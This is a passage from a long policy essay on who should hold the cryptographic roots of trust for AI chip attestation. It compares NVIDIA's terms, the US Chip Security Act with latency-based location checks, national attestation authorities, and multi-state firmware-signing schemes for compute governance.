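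This is a good argument against the operating-licence key and against giving any government copies of device keys. Part of it also applies to NVIDIA, because a root that certifies every NVIDIA GPU is a single point of failure for attestation, whoever holds it. A maker that retains device secrets also has something close to its own escrow system. NVIDIA could fairly reply that its root can't stop a chip and that customers knowingly turn on confidential computing.

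The firmware-signing key is harder to reconcile with the statement. NVIDIA's denial that its current chips contain a kill switch doesn't limit what future signed firmware could do, even if the company fully intends to keep its word. Outsiders also can't easily confirm the denial. The post recommends "independent validation" as part of good security practice, but Gu and colleagues had to call for more transparency about the registers that the H100 leaves exposed in its protected mode.

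### What the current terms give NVIDIA

Customers who use the system also accept NVIDIA's product-specific terms for confidential computing, last modified on 4 September (NVIDIA, 2026). Several clauses affect how far anyone else could rely on the service independently.

Commercial use of NVIDIA's attestation services requires a paid enterprise licence, while development use is free. The licence is non-transferable and lasts for a set term, so each commercial operator has a continuing relationship with NVIDIA after buying its chips. Paying customers get a service-level agreement for the attestation services. Earlier terms for free research use, issued in January 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), excluded that agreement, forbade use in production and barred customers from using the output to develop competing products without written approval. The current terms don't mention regulators or inspectors, so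 a government that wanted to run a verifier for enforcement would have to agree with NVIDIA on which kind of user it was.

The terms let NVIDIA collect IP addresses, GPU identities, service metadata, attestation data and usage data from its software kit. They also require a name and an email address, so NVIDIA can often link a particular GPU to a named customer.

In this clause, the GPU information includes the "device unique identity key pair". Read literally, that includes the private key, and anyone with that key could impersonate the chip. The wording is probably just imprecise, because an attestation needs to send only the public key, and Gu and colleagues found that only a processor inside the GPU can access the private key. But the phrase also appears in both earlier versions from 2025. A relying party with a lot at stake should ask NVIDIA to replace "key pair" with "public key" and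 to state whether it holds copies of any private keys.

The audit clause lets NVIDIA check payment and compliance with the contract, but gives it no right to look at models or data. Customers must keep records of their production use during the subscription and for at least three years afterwards. NVIDIA or an independent auditor can examine the records during business hours, normally no more than once a year, and a customer who has underpaid by more than 5% must pay for the audit. A regulator would learn little from these audits about whether a company had followed rules on AI.

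Under another clause, a customer may not stop its end users from using the service directly from NVIDIA. This protects people who rent machines, because a cloud provider can't make them rely only on its own account of the hardware. It also preserves NVIDIA's direct route to every end user. The clause could cause trouble for a government that wanted all attestations in its territory to go through a national verifier. A cloud company there might have to choose between breaking the law and breaking its contract by blocking NVIDIA's service.

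### Trust Outpost and the limits of a local copy

NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost to customers who want less contact with its servers. The software stores reference values and revocation responses on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for sites with strict data-sovereignty rules and for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get access.

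Trust Outpost is the most substantial concession to local control in the current arrangement. It can keep routine queries, and the information they reveal, inside the customer's own network. But NVIDIA still signs everything in the store, so a ministry that uses it has a local copy of NVIDIA's answers and cannot produce different ones.

The copy also goes out of date. A sample revocation answer from September 2024 in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. If current answers last equally long, an air-gapped site must carry in new ones every day or accept old ones. The terms used to require a customer that served stored answers to its end users to refresh them at least every 24 hours or label them stale, as in the version that NVIDIA (2025) issued in November.

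The September 2026 terms drop that rule. Customers must now publish how often they refresh, warn that NVIDIA may update more frequently, and promptly pass on news of revocations. They may not present an altered answer as NVIDIA's. Each operator can therefore decide how to weigh the risk of a cut-off against the risk of a stolen key.

Reference values are simpler to keep. According to the IETF wiki page *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, outsiders can fetch them from NVIDIA's server, which doesn't specify how long a copy stays fresh, so each client applies its own rule.

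### One country's law, and several makers' roots

The main objection to chip makers holding the roots is that they are subject to the law of their home country. Even if NVIDIA sincerely refuses to build kill switches and its customers have good reason to believe it, a rival government has to consider what the US government could order the company to do, including signing a false certificate. The argument that this arrangement avoids the need to trust a state therefore holds only if the chip maker can resist orders from its own government.

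How much this matters depends on who is checking whom. An American regulator inspecting American data centres can accept NVIDIA's root without much difficulty. If the United States were checking NVIDIA chips in China, it could probably accept the root too, but China would worry about being spied on or cut off, as its regulator's complaint about the H20 suggests. If China were checking data centres in the United States, it would be asking a company under American law to certify that American laboratories had kept a promise to Beijing, a conflict that no contract with NVIDIA would remove.

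Supporters of chip makers holding the roots can reply that a relying party needn't depend on one maker. The combined Intel and NVIDIA check already uses both companies' roots, and Intel's *GPU attestation* calls their services independent verifiers. A forger might then need false certificates from both companies.

How much protection a second company's signature adds depends on how independent the two companies are. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each has a 5% chance of signing a false certificate in a given year. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the only realistic cause is an order from a government with power over both companies, the chance of both could be close to 5%, and the second signature would add almost nothing. The lower figure may be a reasonable guide for a cloud customer who fears a thief or a corrupt employee, but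 the higher one is the reasonable guide for Beijing, because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, under US jurisdiction.

A further weakness would remain even if Intel were a Swiss company. Intel and NVIDIA vouch for different components, so a state that owns the server and attaches an impostor GPU to a real Intel processor needs only one false certificate, for the GPU. The genuine Intel report would not contradict the false NVIDIA report.

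Joint checking would do more against a dishonest maker if two roots covered the same component. *CCxTrust* (2024) goes part of the way by combining the processor's attestation with that of a TPM, whose report includes measurements of an attached GPU's hardware, driver version and software integrity. European companies make TPMs, so this could bring in a root outside American control. However, a TPM signs the measurements that other components give it and can't inspect the GPU to verify them. An external root of trust, which checks firmware on the board itself, would be a better place for a second certificate, but NVIDIA supports only its own there.

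The newest hardware makes the existing division between chip makers less common. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes the CPUs as well as the GPUs, switches and network cards. A relying party that today compares an Intel report with an NVIDIA report would be comparing two NVIDIA reports. China could avoid American roots by accepting only accelerators from Chinese makers, but Washington would then be asked to trust a company subject to Chinese law.

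## The case for national authorities

If a government can order a chip maker to misuse its root of trust, it may be better for that government to take responsibility for the root openly. A ministry answers to a legislature and, unlike a supplier, can demand records from companies it has never dealt with and prosecute people who tamper with evidence.

National control could take two forms. A state could leave the keys with a chip maker and direct how the maker uses them, as the United States has begun to do. Or it could create its own root of trust and use it to certify domestic chips or add a second certificate to imported ones. China has the strongest reasons to create its own root, because it doesn't want American companies to decide which of its chips count as genuine.

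### Why a state might direct a maker's root

It became much easier to argue that national authorities should direct a chipmaker in late 2026. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted anything. He also said NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, after being obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments. NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was also investigating.

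When a customer blocks an inspection, a supplier can do little more than refuse further sales. The supplier has no contract with the customer's customers, and Huang located the smuggling among them. A government, by contrast, can question every company in the supply chain.

Members of Congress also doubted that NVIDIA had tried hard enough. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after closed testimony that the company had probably kept the controls of a video-game chip maker. Mast's committee had already approved a bill on the subject, so he wasn't a neutral judge. But the hearing is a fair example of public accountability, because senators made the head of the company explain himself on the record, which no relying party can do under NVIDIA's terms of service.

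The same hearing produced evidence for the other side. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of clearing NVIDIA's exports and said it had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her accusation is unproven, but if it is even partly right, the department that would supervise the chipmaker had its own reasons not to look closely, and public scrutiny came only after the chips had shipped.

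### Finding a chip by the delay of its reply

A state that directs a chipmaker's root of trust can use attestation to find out roughly where a chip is. This could help in cases like the 2026 scandal, in which a Bloomberg investigation found NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

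Satellite positioning wouldn't help much, because the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. For example, if a company declared that a GPU was in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the Commerce Department could check the claim using a trusted computer, called a landmark server, across the border in Singapore.

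1. The server sends the GPU a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The GPU signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature and the certificate chain, up to the maker's root.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance that the message could have covered in that time.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the GPU can be no farther away than

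300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 × *t* kilometres.

Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 km per millisecond, so the true distance is usually smaller. The server should still use the higher speed, because a smuggler might have a faster radio link. Singapore is about 2,000 km in a straight line from the Chinese island of Hainan, 2,600 km from Shenzhen and 3,800 km from Shanghai.

| Round trip | Farthest possible distance | Which of the three places the reply rules out |
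|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | All three |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | Shenzhen and Shanghai |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Shanghai |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | None |

A fast reply is strong evidence that a GPU is nearby, because a smuggler can add delay but can't remove it. A GPU in Shanghai could never answer Singapore in less than about 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a GPU is far away, since a GPU that really is in Johor could take 30 milliseconds if the network were busy.

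The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If the network takes 5 milliseconds and the signature takes 10, the server measures 15 and can no longer rule out Hainan. It can safely subtract only the minimum time the chip needs to sign. Repeated measurements and landmarks close to the data centres both help, and with several landmarks the chip must lie where their circles overlap. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, expects the method to identify which country a chip is in, which is enough for most export rules.

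The method depends completely on the device key. If a smuggler extracts the key from a GPU, a cheap computer left behind in Johor can sign the challenges while the GPU works in Shanghai. The computer could also sign with its own key if that key had a false certificate. The holder of the certifying root could therefore make a missing chip appear to be anywhere. A government that runs the landmark servers itself still has to trust the maker to certify only genuine keys.

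Someone also needs a list of the chips that should respond to attestation requests. A smuggled GPU in a data centre without an internet connection won't respond, and an inspector will notice the missing response only if they expected one.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Transformer reports estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that a global network would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100 GPUs used rented Google servers as landmarks, so these figures may be too high.

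### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, the American bill on this subject, in May 2025. The first Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Later versions are less strict. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June for the annual defence bill, allows one year and calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a product has been illegally diverted to a country of concern.

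The definition covers several very different mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Whose word the department relies on | Does it use the maker's root? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits or inventories at the approved site | The inspectors' | No |
| Regular declarations by a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary or another approved entity | The company's | No |
| A delay measurement through a trusted landmark server | The chip's, and behind it the maker's | Yes |

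The declarations that Huizenga's text calls "attestations" are companies' statements about their stock and are unrelated to remote attestation. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, also allowed any other method that the department accepted as verifying location with significant confidence. Under this draft, a chip exporter could comply without using any cryptographic keys if the department accepted its method.

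The bill gives the department legal powers over the people who have the keys and the chips, but it doesn't give the department a signing key either. The department could verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It could also demand the information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". This probably means technical descriptions, but a foreign owner would want to know whether it could include keys.

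Penalties come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Huizenga's text also adopts two of that Act's procedural sections, which make the promise of legal remedies look weaker. One keeps much of the information companies supply confidential, and the other exempts export-control decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court. If the department concluded that a Malaysian company had diverted its GPUs, the company would have few ways to contest the finding. Accountability would therefore come much more from Congress than from judges.

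Several clauses reassure buyers that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. But these clauses don't forbid the department from requiring such measures, and another clause in the same list preserves all of the department's other enforcement powers.

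Lawmakers did retreat from stronger controls during drafting. The marked-up draft of July 2025 includes wording on studying workload verification and methods of changing how illegally acquired chips function. The June 2026 text omits both, although the department could still examine any other method it considers appropriate.

### The industry's objections and the defence bill

Chip companies' main objection to the Chip Security Act was that nobody had shown it could work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the bill 42 to 0 that month, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

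The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that NVIDIA had described software-based location verification as technically feasible to develop. It also calls the trade associations' reasoning circular because they wanted the technology proven at global scale before any law required its deployment.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, went further. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could do it. According to the news site Infobae, which relayed the interview, Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. This is one politician's recollection, and he has an interest in promoting the bill. The same article reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at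 Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that delay measurement was also the cheapest option.

By the end of the year, the industry's objection was much weaker for cooperative customers, since NVIDIA was requiring some of them to use software that performs this function. The objection still holds to some extent for smugglers, who possess the hardware and have a strong motive to extract a key.

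By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act, and the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The sponsors got the last approval they needed on 3 December, from Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, shortly before the hearing with Huang.

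*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported the next day that negotiators had made minimal changes and expected to release the package within days. Its sources were anonymous, and Congress had not yet passed the bill. The Act's chances looked good, though, because Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law in December 2026, exporters will have to comply by the end of 2027.

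### NVIDIA's audit requirement and Foster's licences

On 30 November, before the vote, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI hardware, often called neoclouds, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to the company's release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of what the company has sold, and a single large training cluster can contain as many.

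In 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for data-centre operators to monitor the condition of their GPUs. Before the release, TRT World reported that customers would install it voluntarily and that it would estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. The tool relies on the chips' confidential-computing functions, and NVIDIA planned to support Blackwell first.

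Under this arrangement NVIDIA holds the root, writes the software and runs the servers that measure the delay, while the government sees the results. Officials who suspected NVIDIA of protecting a valuable customer would learn little from a check that NVIDIA controls entirely. Running their own landmark servers and verifier would be a cheap improvement, but they would still depend on NVIDIA's certificates.

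NVIDIA's requirement also has no legal force. The company has disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It could drop the requirement once Congress lost interest. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department could make a similar requirement permanent and legally binding, and people who falsified the results could be prosecuted.

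Even a perfect location check would miss one of the main ways Chinese companies get American computing power, which is renting it over the internet. GPUs they rent in Johor would still respond to the landmark in Singapore quickly and accurately. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that foreign cloud services supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that includes a cap on the computing power providers may rent to Chinese firms. To enforce such a cap, officials need to know who is using a chip, which they can learn from a provider's business records but not from the chip's signature.

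Foster wants to add a licensing requirement to location checks. If a check finds a stolen GPU in Shanghai, American officials know where it is but can do nothing to it. According to Infobae, Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027 that would require operators to have licences for advanced processors and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* describes the licence as a condition for operating the chip at all. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was already planning rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

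The Chip Security Act gives the government information and lets it punish people. Foster's plan would change the nature of the system by creating an operating-licence key. Whoever signed the licences could stop a country's AI chips by not renewing them, at the pace calculated earlier from the licences' expiry dates. The published accounts leave open who would sign. Direct control by the Commerce Department would be the clearest case of a state holding a key, and Congress could summon the official responsible. If NVIDIA signed on the department's instructions, buyers abroad would face the same risk, and it would be harder to tell who had made a decision.

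The bill that Congress was about to vote on in December includes a disclaimer that it does not require kill switches, but Foster's bill would have to require something very close to a kill switch. Foreign customers who accept location checks because of that disclaimer could reasonably fear that the next law will remove it.

### How a state could build its own root

China's government has objected to all of this. Its regulator summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over these two functions, tracking and remote shutdown, and had no practical way to confirm the company's denial. According to Quartz, Beijing then warned state-linked companies against buying NVIDIA products on security grounds and urged them to buy domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend.

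The best argument for a separate national root is that it ends a state's dependence on a foreign company, which no promise from that company can do. A state with its own root can keep attesting its chips during a trade war. It also decides when to revoke a certificate, and an owner who disputes the decision can complain to an authority in the same country, in their own language and under the same law. Regulators can also independently determine which machines are in their territory.

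China laid the technical foundations long before its dispute over the H20. It has its own public set of cryptographic algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for fingerprints. The national standard GB/T 29829 specifies a trusted computing platform that uses these algorithms. The platform is built around a security chip called a trusted cryptography module, which is roughly equivalent to a TPM. A later standard describes a control module that checks a computer's firmware before the main processor runs it, much as NVIDIA's external root of trust does on a GPU board.

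An American verifier could still easily check a Chinese attestation signed with SM2, because the algorithms in these standards are published. The obstacle would be deciding whether to believe the organisation that signed it.

Domestic attestation is easier to find on CPUs than on AI accelerators. Hygon, a Chinese company whose server CPUs derive from an AMD design, offers confidential virtual machines that use China's national cryptographic algorithms, with certificates that chain to Hygon's own root. For accelerators, Huawei's researchers described Ascend-CC in 2024, a design in which the chip protects a model from the host computer and attests to the task it is running. The design doesn't show that the accelerators Huawei ships have this protection. If they did, Huawei would be ahead of NVIDIA in one respect, because NVIDIA's attestation reports don't cover the workload.

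The company Hygon signs the certificates, while the state sets the standards and makes the law, which is close to the American arrangement. Once a country has capable chip makers, the two forms of national control become hard to tell apart. The main difference is between states that have such makers and states that don't.

A state without chip makers could certify the GPUs it imports. A national laboratory would challenge each GPU on arrival and check its response against NVIDIA's certificate chain. The laboratory would then sign its own certificate for the GPU's public key, so that the country's verifiers could recognise the GPU without asking NVIDIA. It should certify the permanent identity key, because the H100 derives a new device key when its firmware changes. It would also need to distribute its certificates separately, since NVIDIA doesn't support other organisations' certificates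 on the boards' external roots of trust.

This would protect a country against NVIDIA revoking certificates or closing its online services, but not against NVIDIA's firmware, which the GPU would still need, or a private key that somebody copied at the factory. The laboratory would in effect certify that a chip was genuine by NVIDIA's standard on the day it arrived.

The European Union's eIDAS regulation might be a suitable legal model for national attestation authorities. Each member state supervises the companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures and publishes a list of the approved ones. Other member states must recognise qualified signatures based on those companies' certificates. The regulation concerns people and organisations and does not cover attestation by AI chips. Extending it to chips would give Europe a publicly supervised root of trust without handing the key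 to one government, but would not give it a domestic supply of accelerators to certify.

### The view from rival states and foreign owners

The main objection to national authorities is that their signatures reassure their own governments rather than the foreign governments that need reassurance. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, and a Chinese ministry certified the Ascend chips in a military laboratory. Chinese regulators could rely on the chips' attestation reports, but American inspectors would learn only that someone with access to a Chinese root was willing to sign them.

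For this purpose, a national root of trust is worse than a company's. NVIDIA is at least separate from the government that made the promise, and it could lose other customers over a false attestation. A ministry that certifies its own country's laboratories is vouching for its own government. The same is true of an American agency, even with Senate oversight, because the senators represent the same country.

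When a state certifies chips in other countries, its own officials believe the results, but everyone else worries about what it will do with them. The Chip Security Act shows how one-sided this can be. Huizenga's text excludes chips in the United States, so the Commerce Department would record the location and user of GPUs in Malaysia, while no foreign government would learn anything about GPUs in Virginia. That makes sense for an export control, but it would not let the other side of a treaty check American compliance.

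Even friendly governments get little from it. In response to the smuggling reports, Malaysia's trade minister asked NVIDIA to disclose which companies were buying its GPUs. NVIDIA had meanwhile reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbours. Washington might soon hold a better register of the AI chips in Malaysia than the Malaysian government does. Sharing the register with the host country would be a small concession, and the department might get more accurate entries in return. A later section examines export controls as a record of how states use such power.

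The value of controlling a technology depends on whether buyers have an alternative. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, describes a precedent. In 1998 he voted for a law that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as exempt. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

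The precedent is good, but the Huawei figures are weaker support for it. Beijing was telling state-linked companies to avoid NVIDIA, and Washington had banned the sale of NVIDIA's best chips to China, so Huawei would probably have grown without any tracking plan. Sales in countries where both suppliers can compete freely would be better evidence. Huizenga's text addresses the risk by requiring a yearly assessment of foreign competitors. It also lets the Secretary of Commerce waive the requirements if they burden American companies too much, provided that other export controls have failed to deal with the competition and that Congress gets 30 days' notice.

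## The case for an international body or a group of states

A company or a ministry can hold a root of trust for its own side, but a rival has no good reason to trust either. Supporters of joint control therefore argue that nobody should be able to use the most dangerous keys alone. If a chip loaded new firmware only after both the US and Chinese governments had signed it, neither could use that firmware to spy on the other, and neither would have to trust the other's courts or companies.

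States could create an international agency and give it a key, or they could each keep a key and build chips that require several signatures. An agency could act quickly, because it wouldn't have to wait for governments to agree on each signature. But it would have to be based in some country, and every major intelligence service would want to steal its key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with such authority. It proposes making a device the trusted third party and letting states hold the keys.

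Their paper opens a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. Petrie and Aarne's study of add-on hardware is the technical part. In the last part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cover the politics and work out how states could share control of the devices.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

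The device has two main components, a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. The processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the device. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out, and it can sign and encrypt what leaves. The enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory. If somebody tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the device key. The circuit could also blow fuses in the AI chip to permanently disable it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

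The device is meant to count operations, which NVIDIA's attestation reports can't do. Each guarantee processor would record how much computation had gone into a result and attach a signed receipt before passing the result on. The receipts could then be traced back to the start of the training run and added up. The developer could prove that a model had used less than the permitted total without revealing the exact figure. To prove that no forbidden run had taken place, the developer would have to show that the receipts for declared work accounted for the data centre's whole capacity.

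The designers would publish the hardware design and source code so that each state's engineers could look for backdoors. Publication gives only limited assurance, however. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect suspicious states to insist on designing at least some components together and justifying every choice.

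Under this plan, an international body would agree on the standard design, oversee the factories and keep a register of chip plants, chips and data centres, without needing to hold the keys that control the chips. Factory machines could be locked to the approved design until the body's representative authorised a change.

### How states would sign the rules

Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic arrangement in which the factory stores the public keys of a small set of approvers in each guarantee processor during assembly. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and smaller countries could share a key.

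1. The approvers negotiate a new version of the firmware, including any rules that it enforces. A rule might block training runs above a certain size unless the model has passed specified safety checks.
2. Each approver signs the new version. The guarantee processor installs it only if all the signatures are present and valid.
3. The version carries an expiry date, for example three months away, which the processor checks against its own clock.
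4. The chip's owner installs the next version before that date. Otherwise the chip locks or falls back to a restrictive baseline ruleset.
5. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the life of the current one.

These signatures do the work of a firmware-signing key and, because every version expires, an operating-licence key, which are two of the most powerful keys. The main difference from an ordinary licence is that the same rules apply to everyone, so the approvers can't simply switch off one company's chips. They could still write a rule that hurt one country in practice, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mostly there.

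The expiry date prevents an owner who dislikes a new rule from keeping the old firmware. Owners could instead attest to the version they are running and face retaliation if they don't update. But a state could then delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and be the only one still able to break the new rule.

If one approver's signature were enough to extend a version, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. The chips there couldn't detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority of approvers to sign makes this harder. Remote attestation would also reveal chips running the old version, except those that the state claimed to have lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its private key in a device that numbers its signatures and can't produce two conflicting ones, but Aarne and Petrie leave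 the details to future research.

The baseline ruleset is meant to guarantee that some computation always stays allowed. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, as well as particular workloads that the authorities had once approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. Because the baseline would be irrevocable, any loophole in it would be hard to fix, and Aarne and Petrie expect the ruleset to be very challenging in early versions.

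### Three signatures or five

The number of signatures required determines who can impose a rule and who can block one. Suppose five states hold one key each, and each key is unavailable 5% of the time because of a technical fault or other accident. If the accidents are independent, the options compare as follows.

| Signatures required | States needed to impose a rule | States needed to block it | Chance that enough keys are available |
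|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 77.4% |

For unanimity, all five keys have to be available, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. For three of five, the chances of having exactly three, four and five keys add up to

10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.999.

In general, if a rule needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 states can block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Two refusals out of five still leave three signatures.)

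If each version lasts three months, the approvers have to sign four times a year. The chance that all four signings happen on schedule is about 99.5% under the three-signature rule, but only about 36% under unanimity. Backup keys could raise the second figure a lot, since they deal with this kind of accident.

They don't help with political refusal, because states don't always refuse independently. Suppose that three of the five states are allies who always decide together and refuse 5% of the time. Under the three-signature rule, the other two can't make up for them, so the chance of success falls from 99.9% to 95%. Under unanimity, it rises from 77% to about 86%, because there are now only three independent decisions instead of five. Even these figures are too optimistic for a crisis, when states have more to gain from refusing and are likely to do so more than 5% of the time.

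The three-signature rule also creates a serious espionage risk. Three allies could sign firmware that copied data out of the other two states' chips. Those two states might find the code, since the design is public, but once their current version expired they would have to install the new one or lose normal use of their chips. Under a unanimity rule, firmware could not be used to spy on a state unless that state had signed it. This is probably the best argument for unanimity. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto anyway, because they would fear collusion against them.

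Their proposal to require unanimous approval for new rules but only a majority for extensions is therefore a sensible compromise. With five approvers, any one can stop a new rule, but three have to refuse an extension before everybody's chips lock. It works less well with three approvers, because two can make demands of the third by threatening to withhold an extension.

A state can also veto repairs. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that discovers a flaw, uses it to free its own chips from the rules, and then refuses to sign the fix. The other states can extend the flawed version, which leaves the cheater as the only state not bound by the rules, or let it expire, which locks their own chips but perhaps not the cheater's. Aarne and Petrie admit that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

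One response would be to let four of the five approve security fixes. But somebody would have to decide that an update contained only a fix, and someone could also label the spying firmware in the earlier example a security fix.

### Verifying without enforcing

States could avoid much of this by using the same hardware only to verify claims. The guarantee processor would count operations and sign receipts but never stop the chip. If a state broke the agreement or stopped proving its compliance, the others would have to respond by other means, probably including leaving the agreement themselves.

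Petrie and colleagues say that this version would give states no new coercive power, because a user would always know which claim they were being asked to prove and could decline. This seems broadly right between governments, but it's less reassuring for a company, whose government could make the proof a condition of doing business. Governments can already demand records and send inspectors, but automated proofs that take little effort would make much more detailed demands practical.

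The claim also depends on who controls updates. A guarantee processor in the data path may be able to block data, even if its current firmware never does. If owners have to install every new version, the approvers could add enforcement later. Voluntary updates would prevent this, since owners could decline any version that removed a capability, but some owners would also decline security fixes.

Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable as well. In their simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two rivals, and losing an AI race is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *q* the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Defecting pays if

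*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1.

They suggest that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to hold an agreement together when *W* is 1.5 and *q* is 75%. Those numbers give 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, so the risk would have to be slightly above 11%. In such a rough model, that correction matters much less than the value placed on winning. If *W* is 2, the risk has to exceed 33%.

The form of the agreement affects *q*. If the agreement relies on verification, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as a breach is detected, so the cheater gains little from moving first. If locks in the hardware enforce the limits, the honest side must first get around its own locks while the cheater pulls further ahead. In the model, fast detection might bring *q* close to 50%, and then any real risk of catastrophe is enough to keep a state with a *W* of 2 in the agreement. Binding rules would be better if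 a state could win decisively within hours of breaking them, which Aarne and Petrie don't consider very plausible at present.

An intermediate option needs no outside approvers. An owner could commit its own devices to a rule for a fixed period, in a way that even the owner couldn't undo, and rivals could do the same. Each side would renew its commitment some time before it expired, so that a failure to renew would warn the others.

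### The safeguards against abuse

The authors of the proposal are frank about its dangers. Aarne and Petrie write that a global system for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse, and that governments in charge of it could use it for their own ends. They propose several safeguards:

- States would commit themselves to use the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write this into national law or even constitutions.
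- Only specialised AI chips would have enforcement features, and personal devices would not.
- New rules would need the consent of several states.
- If there were operating licences, a licence from any one of a group of major states would be enough.
- A baseline ruleset would protect small-scale and approved uses.

Requiring several states to consent protects them from each other, but it does much less to protect people whose governments agree. Five governments might all want to block a model that helped citizens get around censorship, and a promise to consider only security threats wouldn't restrain them much, because governments often describe censorship as security. The baseline ruleset would protect these people better, but it may not exist in early versions.

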